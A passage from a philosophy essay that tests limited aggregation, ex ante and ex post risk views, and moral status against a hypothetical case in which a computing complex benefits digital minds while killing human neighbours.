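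The neighbours' safety now depends on how the engineers distribute the benefits. A trillion minutes is about 1.9 million years. Suppose *r* is one tenth, so a gain must be worth at least four years to count against the loss of 40. If the engineers divided the same total among 475,000 minds, each would gain four years, and all of it would count. The benefit would be nearly five times what is needed to justify 1,000 deaths with *k* at 10. Someone who objects to all aggregation will find this no better than version A. Defenders of limited aggregation can answer that four years of life is a serious loss, and that a mind facing it could reasonably press its claim.

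The same point applies to the population forecasts. With Shiller's median forecast of 1.34 billion digital minds in 2050, the original formula allowed the engineers to proceed if each mind gained two hours and forty minutes. Limited aggregation would rule that out. But it would still justify the deaths if 20,000 minds each gained 20 years, because 20 years is half of what a neighbour loses, which is surely enough to count.

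The answer also depends on whether the minds are distinct individuals. If a trillion exact copies were one individual, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom leave open, that individual would gain 1.9 million years, and the objection to adding benefits across different individuals would no longer apply.

### From death to headaches in small steps

The consequentialist Alastair Norcross argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough headaches can outweigh a death. For any harm, there seems to be a slightly smaller harm that would be worse overall if enough people suffered it. Enough cases of paraplegia are worse than a death, enough lost hands are worse than those cases of paraplegia, and so on down to headaches. If each group of harms is worse than the one before, the headaches must be worse than the death.

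Version A fits this pattern in only nine steps. Imagine ten losses, ranging from 40 years of life down to one pleasant minute, each about six and a half times smaller than the one before. Suppose ten people suffering any of these losses is worse than one person suffering the next larger one. Then a billion people each missing one minute is worse than one death, and a trillion doing so is worse than a thousand deaths. Someone who accepts every comparison between neighbouring losses has to explain why the minutes don't outweigh the deaths.

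A defender of limited aggregation can reply that "ought to be chosen over", unlike "is taller than", isn't transitive. Perhaps we should prevent many lost hands rather than a death, and many headaches rather than the lost hands, but still prevent the death rather than the headaches. Norcross finds the results bizarre. In one of his cases, a rescuer can save one life, save a thousand people from losing both arms, or save a million from breaking a leg. Suppose that saving the arms takes priority over saving the life, and preventing the broken legs takes priority over saving the arms, but that broken legs are irrelevant to a death. If all three options are permissible, she may set off to save the life. Then a tree falls and blocks the way to the people with broken legs. She now has to abandon the dying person and save the arms, even though she was never going to help the people with broken legs.

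Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, answers with a Scrabble example. Anne has beaten Bill in all thousand of their games, Bill has always beaten Clara, and Clara has always beaten Anne. You have promised to bet on a final between the three, and since nobody is the obvious favourite, you draw Anne's name from a hat. Then the organisers disqualify Bill. You should now switch to Clara, who always beats Anne, even though you weren't going to bet on Bill. Switching isn't irrational, so the rescuer's change of course need not be irrational either.

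The reply shows that such cycles are coherent, but it doesn't settle which path the rescuer should take when all three are open. Engineers who can only build version A or cancel it face no cycle, though they would if they could choose from a range of designs, each giving slightly smaller benefits to many more minds than the one before.

Kelleher also distinguishes which outcome is better from what we may do. He grants for the sake of argument that enough headaches could make an outcome worse than a death, but denies that this settles whom we should help. Double effect can use this distinction, because its fourth condition concerns what an agent may do. But someone who takes "proportionate" to mean that the good outcome outweighs the bad one has given up the distinction.

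One could instead stop the series by capping how bad any number of headaches can be. Steuwer objects that if serious harms are capped too, then once enough people face a severe disability, saving one more of them is worth almost nothing. We might then have to cure someone's headache instead of sparing another person a severe disability. The Threshold Approach stops the series by rejecting only the comparison that crosses its line, but the harms on either side of that line may be almost equally bad.

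Norcross's *Great Harms from small benefits grow* (1998) argues from risk to a similar conclusion. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, sets out its two premises. The first is that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would probably die. The second is that it is better for the five million to run that risk than for each to have a headache for a day, because it seems reasonable to drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller despite the small risk of a fatal crash. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. Dougherty points out that many non-consequentialists will reject the inference from these rankings of outcomes to a conclusion about what we may do.

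### What people think about irrelevant claims

Critics also complain that philosophers invented the notion of relevance to get the verdicts they wanted. Voorhoeve replies that it is normal to look for principles that explain our firmest judgments and fit with other moral ideas. Kelleher is not sure that anything besides "unshakeable intuitions" can support the notion. If the case for relevance depends so heavily on intuitions, it is worth finding out how many people share them.

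Kneer and Viehoff's *Partial Aggregation* reports three experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 77 participants advised a hospital that could open only one new operating room. The hospital could use it to treat either ten patients every three months for acute appendicitis, which would otherwise kill them, or a larger number for a less serious condition. Participants either gave the number that would justify choosing the less serious condition or answered that no number would. They made six such comparisons between four conditions.

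Among respondents, 94% said that no number of small, mostly painless cysts could take priority over ten cases of appendicitis, and 68% said the same even of benign brain growths that cause constant and often severe headaches. Voorhoeve reports similar overall patterns in an online survey of 532 people, mainly philosophy students and members of a philosophy mailing list, who compared a death with cases of paraplegia and with headaches.

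| Do smaller harms ever outweigh larger ones? | Kneer and Viehoff | Survey reported by Voorhoeve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, in every comparison | 3% | 4.1% |
| In some comparisons but not others | 58% | 63.9% (paraplegia but not headaches) |
| Never | 39% | 31.2% |

Limited aggregation is the most popular view in both groups, and very few people add up everything. But neither sample represents the general public, and about a third of all participants took the strict position, which is hard to defend in the dam case.

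The second experiment tested Kamm's idea directly. Its 109 participants read about Sally, who meets two people dying of cobra bites in different parts of a jungle and has only one dose of antidote. One of them has a husband with a headache that will pass in half an hour, and Sally also has an aspirin. About 55% said she should toss a coin, although going to the couple would do slightly more good. Other participants read a version in which the husband would have mild headaches every week unless Sally treated him at once. Only 22% of these participants chose the coin, and 67% said she should go to the couple.

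People therefore seem to ignore a benefit when it is trivial and count it when it is more serious. Limited aggregation predicts this, though the result conflicts with versions that let any unmatched claim break a tie. But 45% did not choose the coin in the passing headache case, so the intuition that trivial benefits don't count is common but far from universal.

The third experiment gave less support to Voorhoeve's rationale. Of 138 participants, 66% said that no number of fingers saved by surgery could outweigh one life. If people reason as Voorhoeve suggests, those participants should also think that they would have to give up their own finger to save a stranger. Kneer and Viehoff asked participants what injury they would be morally required to accept in order to rescue someone from a burning building. About 41% of those who had put one life above any number of fingers chose an injury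 less serious than losing a finger.

Kneer and Viehoff note that a survey can't refute Voorhoeve, because his claim is about what morality permits, not how people think. But the result suggests that his explanation isn't why most people ignore small claims. A simpler explanation may be that they imagine telling one person he must die and find they can't give someone else's headache as the reason.

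None of the participants had to decide whether to cause a death, and none considered numbers as large as a trillion. Some defenders of full aggregation, including John Broome, argue that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about very large numbers because we can't really picture them. This is a fair objection when someone tries to imagine a trillion pleasant minutes and finds them unimpressive. It has less force against Voorhoeve's test, in which we consider only whether one mind could insist on its minute while one neighbour died.

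## What if one digital mind has as much at stake as a human, or more?

Voorhoeve's test no longer favours the neighbours in version B, where each digital mind stands to lose 40 years, as each neighbour does. A mind that could save either itself or one neighbour would be permitted to save itself, so its claim is relevant and counts towards the total under limited aggregation. That total is 40 trillion years, the same as when every benefit counted, and it still justifies the deaths.

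The strict principle, *b* ≥ *kh*, blocks version B, because a gain of 40 years falls short of the required 400. But it also forbids the dam engineers from releasing the water to save a million people. Anyone who would allow the release but not version B has to explain why a trillion digital lives matter less than a million human ones.

Version C satisfies even the strict principle. One existing mind gains a billion years' worth of welfare, while *kh* is still only 400 years, so the gain is 2.5 million times as large. With *k* at 1,000, the figure for harm used as a means, the gain is still 25,000 times as large as *kh*. Refusing to add up claims protects humans against large numbers of beneficiaries, but not against one beneficiary with an enormous claim.

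*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that digital minds could produce most of the world's welfare just by being numerous, even if they were no better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Easy copying therefore makes version B more likely but gives us no reason to expect version C, which would require a mind whose own life was far longer, faster or more intense than ours.

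### When refusing to add makes things worse

The original formula, *B* ≥ *kH*, also sums the victims' losses, so a gain of a billion years could justify at most 2.5 million deaths. Under the strict principle, one mind's happiness could justify human extinction, because *h* is 40 years whether the fumes kill one person or eight billion.

Limited aggregation can lead to the same conclusion. The formula *B*<sub>r</sub> ≥ *kH* left out small benefits but included every harm, whereas Voorhoeve's principle requires claims on both sides to be relevant. A pleasant minute was irrelevant under limited aggregation because it was only about one 21-millionth of what a neighbour stood to lose. A neighbour's 40 years are an even smaller fraction, one 25-millionth, of what the mind stands to gain. If relevance depends only on the ratio between two claims, the neighbours' lives are irrelevant too, however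 many of them die. The mind would then be a utility monster for limited aggregation, and a worse one than Nozick's, because utilitarianism would not permit killing more than 25 million people for it.

Defenders of limited aggregation can avoid this result. Under the Threshold Approach, a death always counts because it is above the fixed threshold. On Voorhoeve's appeal to self-concern, your claim also stays relevant, because surely you may save your own life even if a stranger would otherwise enjoy a billion good years. Either reply restores the limit of 2.5 million deaths, but that limit does not protect 1,000 neighbours.

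The monster's pleasures can be modest. Suppose one mind will live for a trillion years anyway, and the complex would add one pleasant minute to each year. Those minutes total 1.9 million years, as in version A, but they all go to one individual. Most opponents of adding across people allow adding within a life, because someone who accepts pain now for a later benefit does receive the benefit. If the minutes are added this way, the mind's claim is nearly 5,000 times what the strict principle requires.

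That reason for adding within a life doesn't really fit this case, because the neighbour is harmed and the mind benefits. One might therefore refuse to add up a single individual's small gains when somebody else is harmed to provide them. But the neighbour's 40 years also consist of 21 million minutes, and if minutes never add up to a serious claim, she doesn't have one either. A more promising view is that a continuous stretch of life is worth more than the sum of its minutes, perhaps because people need it to raise children or finish their work. A trillion scattered minutes might then be worth very little. This answers the case of the mind with the pleasant minutes, but not version C, which stipulates that the gain is worth a billion years.

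### Are a trillion copies one individual?

Version A itself could contain a single large claim, if its trillion minds were exact copies and all counted as one person.

It is already unclear how to count AI systems. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, asks whether seventeen instances of the chatbot Claude are one agent or seventeen. The word "copy" is ambiguous too, because a developer can duplicate only the model's weights (the numbers set in training), the weights and the standing instructions, or both of these and the whole conversation so far.

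For exact copies there are at least three possible counts. The table applies limited aggregation to each, with 1,000 neighbours and *k* at 10.

| A trillion exact copies are ... | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a trillion individuals | A minute each: fails | 40 years each: passes |
| one individual, whose experiences add up | 1.9 million years: passes | 40 trillion years: passes |
| one individual, for whom duplicates add nothing | One minute: fails | 40 years: fails |

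*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) gives some support to the last row. It argues that if welfare depends on goals and commitments, two copies with the same commitments have the same interests, even though each copy has them separately. Deleting one need not frustrate those interests, because the other continues the same projects. If so, the engineers in version B could keep one copy running on clean power and delete the rest. They would have to do it soon, because copies acquire different memories and aims as they run, and the more a copy differs from the others, the greater the loss if it is deleted.

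The same paper accepts that each copy may have to count separately if welfare depends on experience. This is hard to deny in the case of pain. If a machine made a thousand exact duplicates of a patient in agony, no decent doctor would treat only one of them.

The middle row is the dangerous one for the neighbours, but opponents of aggregation have a good reason to reject it. Taurek objected to adding up headaches because nobody experiences the total, and nobody experiences 1.9 million years of pleasure here either. A trillion separate streams of experience each contain one pleasant minute, and calling them one person doesn't join them into a single experience. So it seems better to count streams of experience than to settle what a person is.

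Counting persons can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Some philosophers say that when one person splits into two, two people were there all along and shared a body until the split. *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* applies this to six people dividing a cherry pie. One of them is due to be split into a hundred people next week and claims the whole pie on behalf of all hundred. The others would lose 160 units of enjoyment between them, while the extra slices are worth 31 units to each of the hundred, or 3,100 in total. The paper presents this as an absurd result of combining this popular account of identity with adding up people's welfare.

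Digital minds could easily make such appointments. Suppose that one mind will be copied a trillion times next year whatever the engineers do, and that the complex would give it ten extra good years of experience before then. On the shared-body account, a trillion people each gain ten years, a gain serious enough to count under limited aggregation. If we count streams instead, only one mind has the experience, and ten years of it can't justify a death, which is again the sensible answer.

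### A ceiling on any one claim

None of this helps in version C, which has only one mind and one stream. The neighbours need a reason to think that the mind's claim is smaller than it looks, or that the size of the claim doesn't matter. Shulman and Bostrom suggest checking special arrangements for digital minds by asking whether we would endorse them for non-digital minds in similar circumstances. Here that means asking whether humans would accept each reply if they had the larger claim.

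Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared the gap between the best human life and the life of Nozick's utility monster with the gap between us and barely conscious creatures such as oysters, if they are conscious. He thought we could not picture the monster's life "even in the dimmest way". He called the monster deeply impossible, meaning that it would require different laws of nature. He still thought that such cases can partly test a moral principle, and he gave some weight to the utilitarian reply that, faced with a god-like being, we might start to doubt our right to equality with it.

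One very long life is no harder to imagine than Parfit's vast population. We can picture a good year and suppose that a mind has a billion of them, which would take 1,000 calendar years if it ran a million times faster than a human. Chappell's reasons for doubting that the years keep adding value still apply.

With *k* at 10, a limit on the strength of any one claim would protect a single neighbour only if it were below 400 years' worth. If the limit is 100 years, version C fails even if only one person dies, but version B is unaffected, because no mind in it has a claim to more than 40 years.

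The ceiling also has to exclude suffering. Chappell follows Parfit in holding that there is no plausible ceiling on how bad suffering can be in total. If the billion years in version C were years of torment that the complex would prevent, the mind's claim would be as large as before.

*Against Negative Utilitarianism* objects to capping the value of each person's happiness at a million units. Suppose one person could have 10<sup>100</sup> units and another 999,999, or both could have a million. The first outcome seems much better, but the cap makes it slightly worse. Someone who caps only what people may claim from others can agree that the first outcome is better but still deny that anyone may be killed to bring it about.

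It is harder to decide where to set the limit. Some digital minds might have whole lives that contain no more welfare than one good human week. If they limited all claims to that amount, a woman about to lose 40 years would have no stronger complaint than one of them facing deletion. She would rightly suspect them of choosing a limit that suited themselves, and a limit of about one human lifetime invites the same suspicion of humans. Chappell's idea that a normal lifespan is long enough for our main projects gives that limit some independent support. But Shulman and Bostrom describe possible "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate plans without tiring, and a mind whose main project takes a million years could reasonably ask for a higher limit.

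Personal identity might provide a less arbitrary ceiling. David Lewis imagined a man, Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes so much that after 137 years nothing remains of his earlier memories, ambitions and character. On Lewis's view, no single person in that body lasts longer than 137 years. If the mind in version C changed at that rate, its billion years would be spread over at least seven million people. The largest individual claim would then be 137 years, which is too small for the strict principle. Limited aggregation would still add those claims together, although most of the claimants don't exist yet, which on some views weakens their case. A designer could also avoid this ceiling by building a mind that kept its memories and changed slowly.

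### Missed gains and real losses

Perhaps the mind in version C has no serious complaint because it would lose nothing if the engineers cancelled the project. It would go on living happily, as it does now, whereas the neighbours would die if the project went ahead. If the strength of a claim depends on how far someone would fall below a baseline, such as their present condition, the neighbours have strong claims and the mind has none.

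Voorhoeve's principle is part of the answer, because it gives less weight to the claims of people who would be well off without help. But to block version C under the strict principle, a discount would have to reduce the mind's claim by a factor of more than 2.5 million. The baseline therefore has to exclude missed gains entirely, or nearly so.

That is difficult to accept when humans are the ones missing out. Suppose a child is born with a genetic disease that would kill her at ten, and a new treatment would let her live to eighty. If she missed the treatment, she wouldn't fall below anything she has had or could have expected, yet it would be a terrible loss. We could say that she falls below the normal human lifespan. But then we have to say what lifespan is normal for a new kind of mind, and for one designed to run for a billion years, it might be a billion years.

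A baseline can also exclude too many claims. Suppose we measure each individual's losses against what would happen if the engineers did nothing. The minds facing deletion in version B then lose nothing when the project is cancelled, because they would have been deleted anyway. The same is true of the million people below the dam. Excluding such claims would rule out almost every rescue with a harmful side effect.

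Measuring from the present avoids that, but it protects the neighbours only until the mind's long life has begun. Suppose the mind is already running, its first thousand years have gone well, and it has every reason to expect nearly a billion more. Then its clean power supply fails, and only the polluting plant can replace it. Shutting the mind down would now take those years away, so measured from the present, it would lose far more than any neighbour.

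### Equal status and graded status

Ordinary moral equality allows one individual's life to outweigh another's, although a different reply holds that equality rules this out, however splendid the life. Shelly Kagan's *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* uses the term *unitarianism* for the view that similar interests have the same weight whoever has them. A unitarian gives a mouse's pain the same weight as an equal human pain. By the same rule, an interest 25 million times as large as a neighbour's gets 25 million times the weight.

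Equality would protect the neighbours only if it applied to lives, so that each life counted the same regardless of the welfare it contained. Doctors do something close to this when they refuse to favour a cheerful patient over a gloomy one. The benefit to the mind in version C then couldn't justify even one death, because its own survival isn't at stake. If it did face deletion, its one life would be weighed against a thousand. In version B, a trillion lives would still outweigh a thousand.

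Chappell would call this unfair to those with more at stake, because he thinks identical treatment is fair only when everyone's interests are identical. The clearest objection concerns animals. If the amount of welfare in a life makes no difference, poisoning the rats in a hospital kitchen is as hard to justify as poisoning the same number of people, and hardly anyone believes that. People seem quite content with a rule that favours those with more at stake while humans are the ones it favours. The forum post *Humans are utility monsters* argues that people have always treated their own species as Nozick's monster, and some of the respondents to Caviola and Saad suggested that humans may already be super-beneficiaries compared with insects.

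One could restrict equality to persons, meaning beings with something like human reason and self-awareness. Capacities would then matter a great deal up to the human level and not at all beyond it. Kagan considers a view like this and finds it hard to see what could be so special about the range humans happen to fall in.

Kagan himself thinks moral status comes in degrees. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* explains that, on this view, a unit of welfare has more value in a being of higher status. Kagan thinks people have a higher status than animals because they have more of the capacities that matter morally. He accepts that beings with greater capacities than ours could have a higher status still, which he finds humbling but not unacceptable.

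This would make the neighbours' position worse. Suppose a superior mind's interests had ten times the weight of a human's. Even without a long life or unusual pleasures, such a mind would have a claim worth 400 if it faced the loss of 40 years. That is exactly enough to justify a human death under the strict principle with *k* at 10.

Kagan offers humans some reassurance. He thinks moral rules should suit agents with our limited knowledge and motivation, who couldn't manage a separate status for every difference in ability. There would probably be about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults on one of them, so a digital mind only somewhat cleverer than us might share our level. He also thinks workable rules may give severely impaired humans a higher status than animals with similar minds, if people can't bring themselves to treat the two alike. The same reasoning could extend to parents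 who will never accept that a machine's life outweighs their child's. But digital minds might be just as attached to their own kind, and rules designed around their motives could give humans a lower status.

### Can a mind have a thousand times a human's welfare?

The remaining reply is that comparisons on the scale of version C make no sense, as some of Caviola and Saad's respondents suspected. Others thought extra computing power might let a mind make finer distinctions between its experiences without making it much happier.

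*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* goes further and suggests that the best possible experience may be equally intense in every conscious mind, and so may the worst. We have no obvious way to compare the strength of pleasures in different minds, and one of the more promising solutions is to put every mind's maximum at the same point on the scale. A commenter pointed out that no scale can equate both the greatest pleasures and the worst pains of two people if one person's worst pain is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure and the other's is 40 times as intense. The post's author conceded that this probably rules out the simple version of the proposal.

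Equal maximums would also be awkward for humans, because a shrimp that can feel pain could suffer as intensely as any person. Shulman and Bostrom object similarly to methods that count every agent's preferences equally, since these could give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

Some comparisons between minds do seem possible. The same commenter suggests starting with a digital copy of a human brain, whose experiences should match the original's, and then changing it step by step to make its feelings stronger. This might show that the altered mind feels more than the human did, though perhaps not how much more. Doubts about intensity don't apply to a mind that has ordinary pleasures at human intensity for much longer, such as a billion years.

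Too much scepticism about comparing welfare would also undermine the neighbours' case against version A. That case depends on the judgment that losing 40 years is far worse for a human than missing a pleasant minute is for a digital mind. If welfare in two such different minds can't be compared at all, nobody can justify that judgment.

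## Does a reading that refuses to sum survive risk and repetition?

In every version of the computing complex so far, the fumes kill 1,000 people who live nearby. Real pollution, such as a power plant's, usually raises the chance of an early death slightly for many people, and nobody can say beforehand who will die. So suppose the engineers build a tall chimney that spreads the fumes over a billion people, each of whom now has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years of life. The expected death toll is still 1,000, so the original formula, *B* ≥ *kH*, gives the same verdicts. On a reading that compares individuals first, we must decide how much each of the billion stands to lose.

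On *ex ante* views, the strength of each claim depends on people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a possible loss is discounted by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 40 years then counts like the certain loss of about 21 minutes. On *ex post* views, claims depend on the losses that will actually occur, whoever suffers them. If the risks are independent, between 900 and 1,100 people will almost certainly die, and each will lose 40 years.

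On an ex post view, version A is as wrong as it was before, because a pleasant minute is still trivial next to a death. On an ex ante view, the minute is now about one twenty-first of each human's expected loss. Someone who thinks a benefit must reach a tenth of the gravest competing loss to count can still ignore it. Someone who sets the threshold at a hundredth has to count it, and a trillion such minutes are more than enough to justify the deaths. Applying the tenfold weight for harming at this stage would raise each human's claim to 210 minutes, so a single minute for each mind would no longer meet the one-hundredth threshold, but three minutes would.

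As the engineers spread the fumes over more people, each person's ex ante claim becomes weaker, but the expected death toll is 1,000 in every row of this table.

| People exposed | Risk to each | Each person's ex ante claim | With the tenfold weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | Certain death | 40 years | 400 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 15 days | 146 days |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 21 minutes | 3.5 hours |
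| 8 billion | 1 in 8 million | 2.6 minutes | 26 minutes |

The last column also gives the gain that one beneficiary must receive under the strict principle, *b* ≥ *kh*. Because that principle never adds claims together, three and a half pleasant hours for a single mind could justify about 1,000 deaths when a billion people are exposed.

### Should it matter whether we know who will die?

On an ex ante view, the engineers could weaken the case against them by building a taller chimney, even if it saved nobody. They might also prefer not to find out who is at risk. Suppose the fumes kill only people with a rare gene, which 1,000 of the billion carry. Until someone tests for it, everyone has a one-in-a-million risk and a claim worth 21 minutes. A blood test would restore the carriers' claims to 40 years each and could make the project impermissible. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*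 objects that ex ante views make irrelevant information about personal identity morally significant, and this looks like a clear example.

Knowing who the victims are seems to matter in some cases, though. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, adapts an argument from Johann Frick about two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine fails in 1% of cases, so 10,000 children will die, but nobody knows which. The other always works against the disease but kills the 10,000 children who carry a certain gene, and we know who they are. On an ex post view, there are 10,000 deaths either way. Heikkinen thinks we should choose the first vaccine, because it leaves every child with a 1% risk, while the second is certain to kill particular children.

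That seems right when the death tolls are equal, but it would be much less obvious if the first vaccine left 100,000 children to die. The example therefore supports giving some extra weight to concentrated risks, but not discounting a spread-out risk of death so heavily that its weight is comparable to that of a pleasant minute.

Another argument for ex ante views appeals to what is in everyone's interest. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis 2024) describes a vaccine that would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease and give each of them a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccinating them all seems right, because each child's prospects improve, yet an ex post view apparently forbids it because somebody will almost certainly die. The argument doesn't help the engineers, because the people under the chimney get no protection in return for their risk,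 and the project makes each person's prospects slightly worse.

### Would we have to stop building roads?

The people under the chimney fare much better under ex post views, but these views may forbid much of ordinary life. Suppose a new road would save each of its users ten minutes a day for 40 years. That comes to about 100 days, less than a hundredth of what someone killed on the road would lose. If a benefit has to reach a tenth of the gravest loss to count, building the road is impermissible if we expect it to kill even one person, however many people would use it.

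Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, thinks a view with such consequences would be paralysing. It would rule out many construction projects and even driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, since enough such trips will eventually kill someone. Defenders sometimes answer that roads also serve weighty interests, since an ambulance may use the same road as the popcorn buyer. That is true of most roads, but hardly of the highway trees in another of Lazar's examples. We plant them only because they look nice, and eventually a driver will hit one and die.

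The comparison with roads supports the engineers less than it might seem to, because most people who bear the risks of a road also use roads, whereas the people under the chimney breathe the fumes and get nothing in return. An ex post theorist could allow risks to people who get a fair share of the benefits and still forbid the complex. But we also tolerate some one-sided risks, such as the risk that pleasure trips impose on pedestrians who never drive.

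Ex post views also have trouble with doubt about whether anyone will be harmed. Steuwer (2021), in *Limits to Aggregation and Uncertain Rescues*, presents this as a dilemma, which applies to the original complex with its 1,000 neighbours. Suppose the fumes have a 1% chance of being harmless. If we decide separately for each possibility which claims count, the digital minds' minutes count in the possibility where nobody dies, because no serious claim competes with them there. We then discount the claims that count by their probability and add them up. A minute each for about 21 trillion minds would outweigh a 99% chance of 1,000 deaths, even with the tenfold weight. Since some such doubt always exists, limited aggregation would never block anything if enough minds stood to benefit.

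We could instead let a possible death exclude small claims in every possible outcome. Then even a tiny chance of a death would rule out relieving any number of people in moderate chronic pain. Discounting claims by their probability before comparing them avoids this, but brings back the problem of shrinking claims. In one of Steuwer's cases, a ship with 10,000 people aboard is sinking, and there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them is still alive. Discounting divides each possible survivor's claim by 20,000, so small benefits to other people may now count against it, though they would not if we knew who the possible survivor was. Steuwer concludes that the lack of a workable ex post view strengthens the case for ex ante views.

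### Turning uncertainty against the far future

Heikkinen and Emma Curran both use these ideas against longtermism, the view that we should often do whatever makes the very long-run future go best. Their arguments matter here because longtermists, like the engineers, appeal to benefits for enormous numbers of individuals.

In one of Heikkinen's cases, Lisa can spend a million dollars either on saving one person's life now or on a foundation that will treat at least a million minor ailments over several centuries. Anyone who refuses to add up small benefits and weigh the total against a death will tell her to save the life. The case doesn't depend on the beneficiaries living in the future, so it applies equally to the existing minds in version A.

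In the other case, Sarah can give money to about a thousand very poor households or support AI research that has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting a vast number of future people. On an ex ante view, each household has a much stronger claim than any future person. Heikkinen adds in a footnote that we can't give benefits to known people absolute priority, because we would then have to sacrifice any number of unidentified lives to save one identified person. The case therefore assumes that the research does more expected good than the cash, but not overwhelmingly more, so it is a poor guide to astronomically large benefits.

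Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that ex post views also count against most longtermist projects. A philanthropist can save ten dying patients, or halve a one-in-a-million risk that a catastrophe will kill all 100 million people in a country. The second option saves 50 lives in expectation. If the 100 million risks were independent, the philanthropist could tell the patients that saving them would mean about 50 other people would die. But the risks are linked, so either everyone dies or nobody does, and almost certainly nobody will. Curran therefore discounts each of the 100 million claims to reflect how little the donation lowers the probability of death. This makes them too weak to count against the patients' claims, as they are on an ex ante view.

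This would help the original 1,000 neighbours against speculative projects. Suppose the complex would raise by one in ten million the chance that a quadrillion future minds escape deletion and live another 40 years. The expected benefit is four billion life-years, ten thousand times what the original formula requires. Yet each future mind stands to gain only about two minutes of expected life, so Curran would set those minds' claims aside.

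Existing minds in version B, by contrast, each have a claim to 40 years with hardly any discount, provided the engineers can reliably keep them running. Curran's argument relies on how little control we have over the far future, and it does not apply to projects whose effects are highly probable, such as leaving money in trust.

With the tall chimney, the argument works against humans, because here they face the tiny probabilities. Curran applies Voorhoeve's self-concern test to risks. In one example, a child is choking across a road, and a passer-by has to accept a very small risk of being hit by a car to save her. He clearly ought to cross. By the same reasoning, each person under the chimney would have to accept a one-in-a-million risk to save a digital mind from deletion. If we drop every claim that fails this test, we drop all one billion, and saving one mind justifies about 1,000 deaths.

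Linked risks create the same problem on Curran's version of the ex post view. Suppose the plant emits no fumes but has a one-in-a-million chance of exploding and killing all billion people. Each person's claim then shrinks to 21 minutes, so the view would protect people from fumes that kill 1,000 of them but perhaps not from a small chance of killing everyone. Curran acknowledges that many people will see such results as evidence against restricting aggregation, since the same reasoning counts against much of what governments do to prepare for natural disasters.

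### Letting small risks of death count

Francis proposes a view that avoids the worst of these results. Suppose we can save either one known Californian or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk, but it would be absurd to save the Californian for that reason, so the New Yorkers' claims must count. Francis then argues that whether someone's claim counts can't depend on how many other people have the same claim, or on whether their risks are linked. It follows that a small risk of death always counts against a certain death, so the 100 million people in Curran's example also have relevant claims.

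Curran considers a similar idea, deciding which claims count before discounting them, but rejects it because of a case about a flight path. A new route would save many travellers time but expose an island's only inhabitant to a tiny risk from falling planes. If we treat that risk as a full-sized death, no amount of convenience can justify the route. Francis can avoid this by separating two powers of a claim that people usually treat as one. A claim's power to stay in the count depends on the undiscounted loss its holder could suffer, while its power to exclude other claims depends on the expected loss. The islander's claim therefore counts, but it is too weak to exclude the travellers' claims.

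The table applies the three approaches to a billion people with independent one-in-a-million risks. It uses the tenfold weight for harming when adding up totals and leaves out the difficulties that Steuwer raises for ex post views.

| What the complex does | Ex ante view | Ex post view | Francis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a trillion minds a pleasant minute each | Permitted if a minute counts against 21 minutes | Forbidden | Permitted if a minute counts against 21 minutes |
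| Saves one mind from deletion | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Saves 10,000 minds from deletion | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Francis's view is a clear improvement in the middle row, but in the top row it protects humans no more than an ordinary ex ante view does. Francis accepts that trivial benefits can outweigh deaths when nobody knows who will die, and defends this with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, and making screens for aircraft accounts for between 0.003% and 0.01% of the world economy. If pollution is roughly proportional to economic activity, those screens cause about 100 to 330 deaths a year, yet it is far from obvious that we should stop making them. The case for stopping would seem much stronger if making them killed several known people with a rare allergy every year.

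Some of that difference may arise because people rarely think of the deaths when watching a film on a plane. Francis also argues that if only one person lived under the chimney, the digital minds' minutes would presumably count against her one-in-a-million risk, because otherwise nobody could justify imposing such a risk by driving to a pharmacy for aspirin. Adding other people doesn't change her risk. An ex post view that gives the minutes no weight once there are a billion people seems to add up the humans' small risks but not the minds' small pleasures.

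Curran's discussion of ex post claims supplies a good reply to this. The original objection to adding up minutes was that nobody experiences the total. Here, about 1,000 people will lose 40 years each, so the ex post view doesn't rely on an imaginary victim who suffers the sum of everyone's risks. Francis answers that nobody can say who holds such a claim, since each of the billion people is very unlikely to die. That is a real problem for a theory on which every claim must belong to a particular person, but it is a much weaker reason to treat the deaths as if they were a billion lost minutes.

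Lazar tries another combination of the two approaches, asking how much risk a person would have to accept to prevent an expected outcome for others. A digital mind would surely have to give up one minute to prevent 1,000 expected deaths, so it has no claim to the minute. But Lazar also thinks someone would have to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death to prevent nine million expected headaches. If people would likewise have to accept a one-in-a-million risk for the sake of a trillion pleasant minutes, they have no claims either. Lazar's principle then allows the option with the greatest expected benefit, which is to build. One could deny that anyone has to accept a risk of death merely to make others happier, especially when the engineers would be imposing it. Lazar mainly discusses whom to help, which leaves room for that reply.

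### When the same choice comes up a million times

Derek Parfit's *Justifiability to Each Person* (2003) gives an argument against refusing to add up minutes that does not rely on risk. If, in a community of just over a million people, we can give either one person an extra year of life or each of the million others an extra minute, someone who ignores minutes will choose the year. But if this choice arises once for each member, everyone will gain one year and miss about a million minutes, or nearly two years. Everyone will end up almost a year worse off than if we had chosen the minutes every time.

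The argument depends on people taking turns. Each person receives the year in one round and gives up a minute in each of the others, so we can add their gains and losses within a single life. Someone who objects only to adding across lives has no reason to object to this.

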